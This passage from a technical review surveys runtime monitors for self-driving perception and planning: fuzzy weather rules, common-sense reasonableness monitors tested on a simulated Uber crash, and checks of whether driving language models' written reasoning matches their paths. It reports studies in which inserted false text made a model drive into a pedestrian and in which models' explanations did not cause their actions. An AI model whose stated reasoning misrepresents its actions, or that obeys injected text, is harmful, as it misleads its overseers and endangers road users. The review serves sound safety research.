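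Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to having already excluded the conditions in which the detector performs worst, which left little room for improvement. This is partly convincing for hazardous misses, because with only 13 cases, a monitor that raises so few alarms could easily catch none by bad luck. But it doesn't hold for misses of any kind, which they also tested, because the detector still missed at least one object in more than 40% of the images. The fuzzy monitor caught 46 of these 1,088 images, about 4%, and raised 38 needless alarms. Its safety gain of 0.0175 was again the lowest of the five monitors.

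The test also casts doubt on the safety case. Salvi and colleagues expected the share of hazardous misses within the permitted conditions to stay below 0.00051, but the measured share was about ten times that. One likely reason is that the calculation treats each encounter with a stopped car as a single image. At 1.1 m per image, a car that comes into view 30 m ahead appears in about 27 images, and the detector can miss it in any of them.

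### Conditions as limits on use

All objects in an image share the same weather and light, so a rule about them cannot separate a car the detector found from one it missed. It can only accept or reject the whole image. The rules are therefore more useful to engineers deciding where and when a vehicle may rely on its detector than to the vehicle itself, which has to judge one output at a time.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, they tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Without a monitor, the network was wrong in 20.2% of the images. A monitor that checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range had a safety gain of 0.046 and an availability cost of 0.159, so it rejected more than three correct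 outputs for every wrong one. Another monitor checked simple image properties, including brightness. When the researchers strongly altered the brightness of the test images, this monitor rejected all of them, although the network was still right in 39.5%. They consider the availability of such systems too low for safety-critical use, but note that engineers can verify and certify explicit rules about operating conditions.

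A boundary is more useful than a prototype for setting limits. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) map the combinations of fog, darkness and rain in which a detector still reaches an F1 of 0.65. They add artificial weather to KITTI images at nine levels of intensity for each factor, which gives 729 combinations. At each step, their method tests the combination that should settle the most doubtful cases, then estimates the rest. It needed about 69 tests on average to locate a boundary across three factors. For any combination, engineers can then see how much more fog or rain the detector could tolerate.

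Because the traffic scene stays the same while the weather changes, a fall in performance must come from the weather edit. BDD100K cannot support that conclusion because its night-time and daytime images show different streets and cars. However, Li and colleagues used artificial weather and leave open whether their boundaries hold for natural weather on new routes.

They also found that limits do not carry over between detectors. YOLO11s had the highest F1 of three detectors in clear weather, but it was the only one to fall below 0.65 in moderate fog and the lowest light. Using one detector's boundary for another raised the share of wrong decisions from 0.95% to 34.5%. A list of permitted conditions written for one detector may therefore be badly wrong for its replacement.

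A car could also respond to bad conditions by lowering the confidence score at which its detector reports an object. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tried this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. On BDD100K, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night when it used a threshold set on clear days. Separate night-time thresholds brought the misses back to the target but resulted in 43 to 117 false boxes per image.

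Applying any of these limits requires information about the current conditions. BDD100K images come labeled with weather, scene and time of day, but a car on the road has to determine these itself. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from camera images alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog.

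## Common-sense monitors that settle disagreements between subsystems

A monitor can use common sense to judge a single output, which it cannot do with rules about weather and light. For example, it can reject a report that a mailbox is crossing the street, because mailboxes do not move by themselves. *Reasonableness Monitors* (Gilpin, 2018) proposed that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbouring parts are doing. A missing explanation is then evidence that a part, or the communication between parts, has failed. A reasonableness monitor is a black-box verifier based on this idea. It compares one subsystem's output with common-sense facts and rules, and returns a verdict with reasons.

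In the doctoral thesis *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) placed such monitors around several subsystems of a car and added a component that settles their disagreements. The architecture shares the thesis's name and is abbreviated ADE.

### A mailbox crosses the street

The monitor's input is a short description, such as a caption a vision network might produce for a camera image. For "a mailbox crosses the street", a parser extracts the actor (mailbox), the verb (cross) and the object (street). The monitor then classifies the verb as ingesting, expelling, grasping, moving or propelling. These five categories come from the researcher Roger Schank, who described the meaning of verbs with a small set of basic actions.

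To choose one, the monitor searches ConceptNet, a free database of everyday facts such as "a dog is an animal". It follows the "is a" links from the verb until it reaches a word that stands for one of the actions, in this case "move". It sorts the actor into a broad category in a similar way, for example person, animal, plant, object or vehicle. Gilpin writes the rule for movement as a logical implication, like the body-part rule for detectors:

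x is animate ∧ x is located near y → "x moves across y" is reasonable

A woman crossing the street meets both conditions, since a woman is a person and people are often near streets. A mailbox also stands near streets, but it is an object and therefore not animate, so the monitor labels the description of a mailbox crossing the street unreasonable. The facts it used become the justification. Following the pattern Gilpin gives for a moving laptop, the justification would be that mailboxes are objects, that objects do not move by themselves, and that nothing else in the description accounts for the movement.

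Adding "in a hurricane" can make the monitor accept a description it would otherwise reject. The monitor then classifies the event as propelling instead of moving, because a storm can push an object. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand. Vehicles have their own category because they move even though they are not alive.

The rule only establishes when a movement is reasonable. ADE's monitors treat anything they cannot show to be reasonable as unreasonable, so a fact missing from the database can make them treat a reasonable movement as unreasonable.

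### A hundred descriptions and a hundred raters

In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) tested the monitor on 100 invented descriptions, half of them reasonable. It judged 82 correctly. Gilpin traces 14 of the 18 errors to ConceptNet and the other four to the parser. One error involved a description of a hamburger crossing the street. ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal, so the monitor concluded that a hamburger "is an animal that can move on its own".

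The monitor rejected ten reasonable descriptions and accepted eight unreasonable ones, so its alarms had a recall of 84% and a precision of 81%. Precision would be much lower in a car, where most of a vision network's output is reasonable. If one description in a hundred were unreasonable, the same error rates would produce about eight correct alarms and 198 false ones per 1,000 descriptions.

A version for driving decisions judged all 24 of its test cases correctly. The cases were every combination of four traffic-light states, three manoeuvres and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, few enough for the rules to cover them all.

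Gilpin and Kagal also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations were about perception and half about driving decisions. The mean rating was 3.94, although a poster by Gilpin, also titled *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, gives it as 3.97. *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019) reports that explanations of reasonable behaviour scored slightly higher than those of unreasonable behaviour, but the difference was not statistically significant.

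These ratings measure how convincing a text is. Participants did not have to use the explanations for anything, such as deciding whether to trust a detection. *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations* argues for a more demanding test, in which a person and a machine share a task they can complete only with the help of explanations.

### Combining the verdicts

ADE models a car as three subsystems: vision, LiDAR and tactics (brakes, steering and power). Vision produces labels, LiDAR produces distances and tactics produces a log of control signals, so ADE first translates everything into the same kind of symbols. For example, a program that looks for edges and simple geometry may turn a large set of LiDAR distances into "moving, 5 ft tall, top left". Each monitor then applies its own rules. If their verdicts conflict, a component called the explanation synthesiser determines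 which subsystem to trust.

The synthesiser has a ranked list of priorities: the passenger's safety, the passenger's sense of safety, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first, using two rules that can be simplified as follows:

x is moving ∧ x is near ∧ x is large ↔ x is a threat

the car keeps its speed and direction ∧ there is no threat → the passenger is safe

The synthesiser starts from the goal "the passenger is safe" and works backwards through the rules to the facts that would establish it. This produces an argument tree with two main branches, one for steady driving and one for the absence of threats. The second branch requires every object to be stationary, distant or small. If a subsystem reports an object that is none of these, the goal fails, and the synthesiser gives that report precedence over conflicting ones.

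An investigator can answer a "why" question by following the tree from a conclusion down to its facts. A warning about an object, for instance, would lead back to the LiDAR data that showed it was moving, near and large. To answer a "what if" question, the investigator could change one of these facts and evaluate the tree again. If the object were small, it would no longer count as a threat, so the warning would disappear. Gilpin expects such answers to be useful in legal proceedings. They accurately describe the synthesiser's reasoning, but they do not explain why the vision network chose its labels.

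Because the LiDAR has its own monitor, ADE does not need the vision network to report an object first. In the street scene with the billboard, ADE could warn of the missed pedestrian as soon as the LiDAR could see enough of the person. But these rules consider a pedestrian only as a threat to the passenger, and whether a small child would count as one depends on where engineers set the limit for "large".

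### The Uber crash in simulation

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car fitted with Uber's driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The 49-year-old victim was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the board's preliminary report, which Gilpin quotes, radar and LiDAR registered the pedestrian about six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h). The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control. The safety driver was not paying attention.

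Gilpin and colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin manually altered the LiDAR data to reflect the bicycle's length and set the vision labels to switch between the three classes. ADE then processed the simulation logs. The table summarises each monitor's input and conclusion.

| Subsystem | Symbols | Verdict | Reason |
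|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Vehicle, bicycle, unknown object | Unreasonable | The three have nothing in common except that they can be in the same place |
| LiDAR | Moving, 5 ft tall, top left | Reasonable | A moving object of this size is large and should be avoided |
| Tactics | Moving quickly, straight ahead | Reasonable | The car has been doing this for the last ten seconds |

The LiDAR's object met all three conditions for a threat. The synthesiser therefore discounted the vision labels, relied on the LiDAR and recommended that the car "veer and slow down". In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin reports repeating the simulated accident three times to make sure the results were consistent.

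ADE's reason for veering is weak. Its output describes the car as "traveling too fast to suddenly stop", which resembles a general driving rule against sudden stops at high speed. But at 43 mph the car would travel about 115 m in six seconds, and moderate braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped it in about 62 m. The published rules for passenger safety do not include a stopping-distance calculation.

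The simulation also made the problem easier than it was for the real car. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's software reset its tracking whenever it changed the classification, so it did not recognise that the pedestrian was moving into the car's path. "Moving" is one of the three facts ADE needs to identify a threat. ADE could have helped only if its LiDAR program had tracked the object regardless of its label and the car had been able to act on the warning. Gilpin processed the logs afterwards, so the simulation does not show whether ADE could have reached its conclusion within six seconds.

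Investigators also faulted the design for making no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, WNYC reported in *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Common-sense rules can have the same gap. A monitor whose facts placed pedestrians only on pavements and crosswalks would have flagged a correct detection of the victim as unreasonable.

### Scrambled labels in nuScenes

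For a larger test, Gilpin inserted errors into a small version of nuScenes with 18,538 labelled objects. She gave about half of the objects in each frame either a wrong label or a wrong size, which she produced by adding as much as two standard deviations. The table shows average percentages from ten randomised runs. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming exactly half of the objects were wrong.

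| Method | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed errors | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesiser | 85.6 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 85 | 86 |
| Always trust one subsystem | 88.9 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 94 | 86 |
| Passenger-safety rules | 93.5 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 97 | 91 |

The safety rules thus reduced both kinds of error. But half of the objects were wrong, far more than a useful detector would get wrong. ADE raised an alarm for nearly 10% of the correct objects. If only one object in a hundred were wrong, ADE would raise about 97 correct alarms and 950 false ones per 10,000 objects.

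Randomly exchanged labels are also easier to catch than a detector's typical mistakes. When a pedestrian was relabelled as a traffic cone, the monitor flagged the object as too tall for a cone. A van mislabelled as a truck would be harder to catch by size. Gilpin wanted to test ADE on the errors of real detectors too, but could not find suitable trained models for nuScenes.

A more serious problem is that the explanation in the traffic cone example ends with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", although the supposed cone was a real pedestrian. In the Uber simulation, ADE discounted the labels but kept the evidence that something was there. If a car ignored the object as well as its wrong label, it would miss the pedestrian.

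### The cost of writing common sense down

To use ADE in another machine, engineers have to describe the machine's subsystems, build a monitor for each and set the priorities. Some of this can be automated. Gilpin wrote a script that searched the Massachusetts driving manual for words such as "if" and "because" and turned the matching sentences into 221 rules, but only 90 remained after filtering. Traffic rules also vary locally. Massachusetts allows right turns at a red light, for example, but most junctions in the Boston area prohibit them.

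ConceptNet needs similar attention. It has very few links for "ingest", so Gilpin used "eat" and "drink" to represent that action. Adding facts would fill some gaps, but the hamburger error came from a wrong fact.

The monitor receives only the description, not the image, so it can accept a description that is reasonable but false, such as "A woman is crossing the street" when the road is empty. Gilpin acknowledges that machine-written captions often describe a sensible scene that does not match the picture. The monitor can also reject a true description that omits a detail. If someone is pushing a mailbox across the street on a trolley and the caption mentions only the mailbox, the monitor will label it unreasonable.

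Some newer systems keep the rules but make them more flexible. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses default rules with exceptions, which let a system draw a conclusion and revise it when new information arrives. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) checks a vision model's labels against the behaviour of nearby vehicles. If several cars are driving through a junction, their light is probably not red. Adding these rules improved every reported measure over the vision model alone. The rules apply only to images that meet their conditions, so they cannot check a traffic light on an empty road.

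### Language models in place of rules

Other researchers use language models as the source of common sense. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes them as a possible "cognitive engine" for driving because they learn a lot of everyday knowledge in training. A language model is unlikely to mistake a hamburger for an animal, even without a rule written for that case. However, its explanation is generated text rather than a record of the facts and rules behind a verdict. Language models that explain driving decisions have the same weakness.

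*DriveAgent* (2025) uses language models to reason about camera images and LiDAR data. One of its tasks was to detect misplaced sensors from LiDAR data. Its accuracy on this task ranged from 50% to 69.9% depending on the route, compared with 47.5% to 65.05% for a language model prompted without examples.

*Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026) retains a separate step for settling disagreements. It criticises earlier systems for giving a language model perception outputs as fixed facts, even when the camera and LiDAR data conflict. In its design, separate components for camera, LiDAR, radar and combined sensor data output their findings in a common format. A coordination module matches the findings that refer to the same object and reconciles their details before passing them to the language model. The language model replaces the hand-written common sense, and the coordination module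 does part of the synthesiser's work.

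## Language models that explain what a driving network does

In some automated cars, a driving network turns camera images directly into a planned path, or into steering and braking commands, without a separate perception network. There may then be no list of bounding boxes for a verifier to check. A language model can instead justify an action with a sentence such as "the car slows because the light is red". A verifier can check "the car slows" against the path and "the light is red" against the scene. It is harder to check that the car slows because of the light, since that depends on what happened inside the network.

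### Sentences tied to the controller's attention

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes an early system that generates such sentences. Its driving network, the controller, predicts the car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam images. It divides each image into 240 regions and gives each region an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The controller multiplies each region's features by its weight and calculates its commands from the sum, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to that sum.

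A second network writes the sentence. It receives image features and the controller's two predictions, and Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the image regions it uses:

- **Strong alignment:** it reuses the features that the controller has already weighted.
- **Weak alignment:** it calculates its own weights, but training penalises any difference from the controller's.
- **Rationalisation:** it calculates its own weights without a penalty.

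The penalty for weak alignment is proportional to the sum of c × ln(c/e) over all regions, where c is the controller's weight for a region and e is the sentence writer's. Suppose there are only two regions, the traffic light and everything else, and the controller's weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the sentence writer uses the same weights, the sum is 0. If it uses 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is about 0.83.

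Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and then froze it, so the generated text cannot affect how the car drives. The text generator is post-hoc and white-box, but it is not a verifier because it never raises an alarm.

To obtain example sentences for their dataset, BDD-X, Kim and colleagues asked people to watch 77 hours of driving videos as if they were driving instructors, and to write down what the driver did and why. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are observers' rationalisations, and that no one can supply the controller's real reasons as ground truth.

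They first scored the generated explanations by their similarity to the human ones. On CIDEr-D, which gives more weight to matching distinctive phrases, weak alignment scored 69.5, strong alignment 66.1 and rationalisation 62.0. However, both aligned versions used a controller trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions. With the controller setting used for rationalisation, the aligned versions scored only 64.2 and 62.2.

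Human judges then rated explanations for 250 stretches of video. At least two of three judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% of the rationalisations and 62.4% of the explanations with strong alignment. The best and worst versions differ by only nine explanations, which could easily be due to chance.

A sentence can score well on both tests if it fits the video, even if the controller braked for another reason. Attention weights don't establish the reason either, since Kim and colleagues note that a region with a high weight may still have no effect on the output. They call the aligned versions introspective, but Alaniz and Akata later cited a sentence from this work as an example of post-hoc rationalisation. Zeynep Akata is an author of both papers.

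### A language model that the car can bypass

*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the language model part of the driving network. The network's first stage, the backbone, combines camera and LiDAR data into 552 lists of numbers, of which 432 describe regions of the camera image and 120 describe squares of the road seen from above. A small network converts each list into the format the language model uses for words.

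The language model has 135 million parameters. It takes the backbone's features rather than an image of its own, along with the car's speed, the next target point on the route and a question such as "What should the ego do next?", where "ego" means the car itself. One answer was "remain stopped due to the pedestrian".

The planner, which chooses the path and speed, receives 16 further lists of numbers, called reasoning tokens, instead of these words. DRIFT produces the tokens by condensing the language model's activations as it generates the answer. The planner uses them together with the overhead features and the car's current state. A small surrogate module learns to predict the same 16 tokens from the overhead features alone, so the car can bypass the language model and still supply the planner with reasoning tokens.

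The language model can therefore change how the car drives when it is running. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues train it jointly with the driving network, and it does not check the planner's output, so it is neither post-hoc nor a separate verifier.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested DRIFT on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. DRIFT scored 95.97 without the language model. Running the language model for every second image raised the score to 97.03, but running it for every image gave only 96.06. They chose the best rate on the same routes, so they treat the gain as only indicative. On real driving data from the NAVSIM benchmark, DRIFT scored practically the same without the language model (87.4) as with it (87.3).

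On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for vehicles and robots, DRIFT took 35 ms per image without the language model and 172 ms with it. SimLingo, an earlier driving model with a larger language component, took 418 ms on the same device.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues argue that the language model's text is grounded in the information the car uses for driving, because the planner and the language model share the backbone's features. But the language model can still misinterpret those features. At an earlier stage of training, it answered "accelerate" even though the backbone had clearly registered a pedestrian crossing the road. Further training on driving commentary corrected this answer.

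### Driving first and explaining later

*RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) also starts from SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, which processes images and generates both text and driving actions. It uses distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The student learns to reproduce SimLingo's image features, some of its other internal activations, its planned path and its probabilities for each next word. The student's driving score on Bench2Drive was 34.05 when it was trained without the teacher and 85.17 when it was trained with it.

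The student has one image encoder and two branches. The driving branch uses the image features, the car's speed and target points on the route to plan a path. The language branch generates commentary from a compressed version of the image features. Huang and colleagues trained the driving branch first and froze it before training the language branch, so the commentary cannot affect the driving. The language branch is part of the same model and, like DRIFT's, gives no verdict.

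On the road, the car would run only the driving branch and record its camera images. After a failure, an engineer could run the language branch on the images that preceded it. Huang and colleagues show three examples from simulation, one each of the car leaving its route, running a red light and hitting a vehicle ahead. In the red-light example, the comments described the car stopping for a red light and later continuing its turn after the light had turned red again.

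The commentary can save an investigator time, but it is not a record of the decision. Huang and colleagues do not list the planned path among the language branch's inputs, and they did not test whether the branch's comments identified the cause of a failure. The method also requires someone to already know that a failure occurred.

The table shows their speed measurements on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. SimLingo-BASE is a version of the teacher without language.

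| Model | Generates text | Driving score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.07 | 1,544 ms |
| SimLingo-BASE | No | 85.94 | 41 ms |
| RT-VLA | Yes | 85.19 | 196 ms |
| RT-VLA | No | 85.19 | 34 ms |

Huang and colleagues report that RT-VLA runs 44.8 times faster than its teacher when RT-VLA generates no text, and 7.9 times faster when it does. The teacher generates text in the 44.8-fold comparison. Without text, RT-VLA is only 1.2 times faster than SimLingo-BASE, so nearly all of the 44.8-fold gain comes from leaving out the text.

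The 7.9-fold gain comes from a fairer comparison, but it depends on how efficiently the software runs the teacher. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used optimised software to cut SimLingo's running time to 418 ms on the Jetson, a much weaker processor than the A100. Optimising the teacher equally well on the A100 would probably make the student's advantage much smaller.

The quality of the commentary fell only slightly, from 51.8 for SimLingo to 50.9 for RT-VLA, as scored by a language model that compared it with reference texts. As with the 2018 sentences, the score measures how closely the commentary resembles an expected explanation.

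### Checking the written reasoning against the path

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a separate verifier for Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model from Nvidia with 10 billion parameters. For each plan, Alpamayo generates a short text such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", followed by a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The verifier raises an alarm if the path does not match the manoeuvre in the text. It is black-box, since it receives neither Alpamayo's activations nor the camera images. Its most accurate version also uses a detailed road map.

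This approach treats the text as a specification for the path, which makes sense only if the text is sound. Yu and colleagues therefore compiled DriveAlignBench, a set of 150 pairs of texts and paths. They generated the pairs in AlpaSim, a simulator that uses scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators judged a text reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasoning was coherent.

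Fifty of the texts, a third of the total, failed, and 43 of those contained a claim that the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was actually in the next lane. Texts about routine driving were reliable more often than texts that required an understanding of the road layout. For example, 40 of 52 texts about following another vehicle were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

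The annotators then compared the 100 reliable texts with their paths and found 26 mismatches. One annotator labelled most of the pairs. A second labelled ten of them independently and agreed on every match or mismatch.

Yu and colleagues tried three ways of detecting the mismatches automatically. The first, which is rule-based, uses a dictionary of 200 phrases to turn the text into a list of actions, derives a second list from the path's speed, acceleration and curvature, and raises an alarm if the lists differ. The other two use an AI model as a judge to score how well the text matches the path from 1 to 5, and raise an alarm if the score is 1 or 2. One of these gives the judge only the text and the path, while the lane-aware version adds the car's distance from the centre of its lane at each point.

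In the example with the bin, the car moved left relative to the centre of the lane, from 0.96 m on the right to 0.54 m on the left, which matches the description "nudge left". The path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved to the right, so without the lane as a reference, the description would look wrong.

The table shows results on the 100 reliable texts.

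| Version | Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Path only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Path only | Jev 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.09 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
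| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge. The small Qwen model with lane data did better than the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 without it. The rule-based version is very fast, but its F1 of 0.38 is below the 0.41 that a verifier would get by flagging every pair.

Alpamayo produces ten plans a second in these tests, so a verifier that checks every plan has 100 ms for each. Jev comes close to that speed because it returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, but about half of its lane-aware alarms were wrong. The DeepSeek judge could check only about one plan in 38.

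Mismatches between a path and its text were also a sign of danger. Nine of the 100 paths would have created a hazard, and seven of these did not match their text. The lane-aware version flagged all seven with each of the four judges, but it also raised 18 to 38 alarms for the 91 safe paths. On a separate set of 15 dangerous paths from hazardous scenes, it flagged seven to ten, depending on the judge. These tests used recorded plans, so the alarms did not affect what the car did.

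Testing only reliable texts makes the task easier than it would be on the road. Eight of the full benchmark's 17 dangerous paths belong to the 50 unreliable texts that the test left out. A car would need to screen out such texts automatically. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a related step in which a system checks each stated fact against the scene.

Without such a step, the verifier would miss both errors in the street scene with the billboard, because the driving model's text would agree with its planned path. If the model mistook the photograph for a real car, it might generate "stop for the vehicle ahead" and plan a stop. If it missed the pedestrian, it might generate "keep lane, since the road is clear" and drive on.

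### Text that fits an action without causing it

A red light can cause a driving model both to brake and to generate a sentence about the light, even if the sentence doesn't affect the braking. The sentence then matches the action because both depend on the same scene.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues measured how often this happens. They built a second version of DRIFT in which the language model learned from the same commentary but the planner never received its reasoning tokens. On Bench2Drive, the text still agreed with the planned speed in 87.2% of cases, compared with 65.6% for always giving the same answer. In the normal version, agreement was 93.2%. For steering, the two versions were practically equal, at 85.2% and 85.0%. Most of the agreement therefore occurs even when the text cannot influence the planner, probably because the language model and the planner learned from the same expert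 driver.

Replacing the text before the model plans its path is a more direct test. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this with ORION, a driving model whose text agreed with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. They took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the planned distance at 82% of the steps, by an average of 0.44 m over three seconds. Randomly shuffling the same words had almost exactly the same effect, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, so the text influenced the path regardless of its meaning.

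Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Its text often disagreed with its action, but the meaning of inserted text affected how it drove. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a car ahead while the road was empty, the simulated car fell about 20 m behind its normal position within six seconds.

They then inserted text saying the road was clear while a pedestrian stood near the kerb. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped without the inserted text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the same text had no effect. Text that steers the car explains its behaviour better, but it can also cause a crash if it is false. These effects may be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo learned from real images and the test used simulated ones.

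Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models on recordings of real drives. They changed the meaning of each model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to exclude reactions to wording alone. They compared the result with the change in the path when they blanked out the cameras.

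Changing the meaning of the text had 14% to 19% as much effect on Alpamayo 1.5 as blanking the cameras. For ORION and another model, AutoVLA, the average was about 3%, compared with about 16% for deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler. Those two models thus depend more on having some text than on what it means.

Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the side given in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. But they determined the side from the path's end point and describe no correction for bends in the road, so the path around the bin would have counted as a contradiction. Some of the 84 apparent contradictions may have the same explanation, although this is hard to verify without the lane data.

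*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, 2026) tested driving models on questions about causes in traffic scenes and found no correlation across models between how often they answered correctly and how accurate their paths were.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, ignored the text and removed objects from the camera image one at a time to see which changed the path of Alpamayo 1, an earlier model in the same family. Removing a red traffic light shifted the path by an average of 0.76 m, compared with 0.23 m for a green one. In one of the 210 scenes, however, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Only about 40% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there when the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds.

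### What a mismatch can reveal

Checking whether the text is consistent with the path doesn't require knowing whether the text influenced the path. If the text is "stop for the pedestrian" and the path continues at 30 km/h, something is wrong either way. *Seeing Is Not Steering* cites a test in which small changes to the camera image altered the path of another Alpamayo model, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the text stayed the same. A consistency check could catch such a failure, though it wouldn't show what caused it.

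The check may even work better when the text does not steer the car, because the text is then a second, partly independent response to the scene, and an error in the path won't necessarily appear in it. Text that does steer the car is a more faithful justification but can be less useful for detecting errors, because a false statement can produce a path that matches it perfectly.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state the logic formally. They divide the text into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then check five pairs for consistency:

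- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

If the path resulted from this chain of reasoning, a perfect judge would find all five pairs consistent, so a single mismatch found by such a judge proves that it did not. But a model could compute its path in some other way and still generate a text that matches it at every point. Foutter and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

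In practice, judges make mistakes, and even a real mismatch can be harmless. Nguyen and colleagues observed that Alpamayo's text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. In DriveAlignBench, 19 of the 26 mismatched paths were safe. As with two disagreeing detectors, a mismatch also doesn't show whether the path or the text is wrong. "The path does not match the text" therefore accurately explains why the alarm was raised but is little help in deciding what to repair.

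One remedy is to react only after mismatches in two consecutive plans. Yu and colleagues tested this on 92 of their pairs, using the lane-aware version with the Qwen judge. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.88, but recall fell from 0.88 to 0.60. At ten plans a second, the extra wait is only 0.1 seconds if the judge can keep up.

Other researchers try to make the text more faithful during training. Foutter and colleagues trained a critic called Pinocchio to recognise inconsistencies and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. This raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% compared with a leading method that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% compared with training on path accuracy alone. But the measure is still based on consistency, so a model could learn to score higher by writing text that matches better, without changing how it computes its path.

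*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) instead derives its training text from a rule-based planner. It records which constraints were active, which paths the planner considered and how the planner scored them. It then converts this record into the reasoning that a driving model learns to generate along with the path. The text is true of the rule-based planner by construction, but the driving model is a different system and could learn to imitate the text and the path separately.

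## Testing whether a justification is true of the network

Researchers can test a driving model's text by replacing it and checking whether the car takes a different path. A perception network never receives the parts a verifier cites, such as wheels and arms, as text, so researchers have to change the image or the network's activations instead. They also need separate tests for whether the wheels are in the image, whether the verifier relied on them, and whether the perception network did.

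The table shows what researchers have tested for each design.

| Design | The feature is in the scene | The verifier relied on it | The perception network relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept classifier for crops | Accuracy for each part, before tuning | Yes for the scores, untested for the parts | Untested |
| Body-part probes | Overlap with labelled parts | Yes for the scores, untested for the parts | Untested |
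| LiDAR and car shapes | Untested | Yes, by calculation | Untested |
| Fuzzy rules for weather and light | Untested | Yes, by calculation | Untested |
| Common-sense monitors | Untested | Yes, by recorded facts and rules | Untested |
| Text from driving models | Annotators checked 150 texts | Untested for AI judges | Tested by changing the text or removing objects |

In the designs of Keser et al. and Schwalbe et al., the parts can affect the verdict only through their scores, but a score named "wheel" or "arm" may respond to something other than wheels or arms. Some published evaluations address none of the three claims. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* assesses the interpretability of its rules qualitatively, by presenting them in readable form. Gilpin's raters judged how convincing an explanation was. Aghajanzadeh et al. scored DRIFT's text partly by the word sequences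 it shares with reference answers.

### Hiding the wheel

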